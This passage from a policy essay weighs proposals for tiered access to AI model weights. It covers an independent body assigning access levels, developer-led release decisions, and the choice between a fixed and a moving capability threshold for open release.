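Another reply is to allow openness only for weaker models. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access. Models meant for learning would have open weights and allow anonymous use. More capable models, for research and business, would come with identity checks and usage terms, though some might still have open weights. The public could not download the most capable models. An independent body would assign each model a level based on its abilities, autonomy, purpose, safety record and where people use it. The model would get the strictest level that any one of these factors required.

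This would preserve an exit for most everyday work, but it would give the independent body a great deal of power, and critics of concentrated control would ask who appoints its members. Tse and colleagues prefer to leave the decision with developers, who would judge each release by what a well-resourced attacker could do with the weights and how well society could cope. Developers would publish low-risk models, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and withhold those with unacceptable risks. That avoids a central authority, but a developer eager to release its model would be the one deciding whether the risks were acceptable.

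Any such system also needs a rule for what counts as "weaker" as models improve. A fixed limit on abilities would leave open-weight models further behind each year, until they were a poor alternative to closed ones. A limit that moved with the best closed models, for example by allowing open release after 12 months, would keep open models useful, but it would eventually allow the release of any dangerous ability, whether or not defences had improved. At the pace Mozilla measured, a 12-month gap would also mean that closed models could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as open ones could. The older model might be enough for a hospital that needs summaries of its records, but it might not be enough for a company defending its network against attackers who use the newest closed models.
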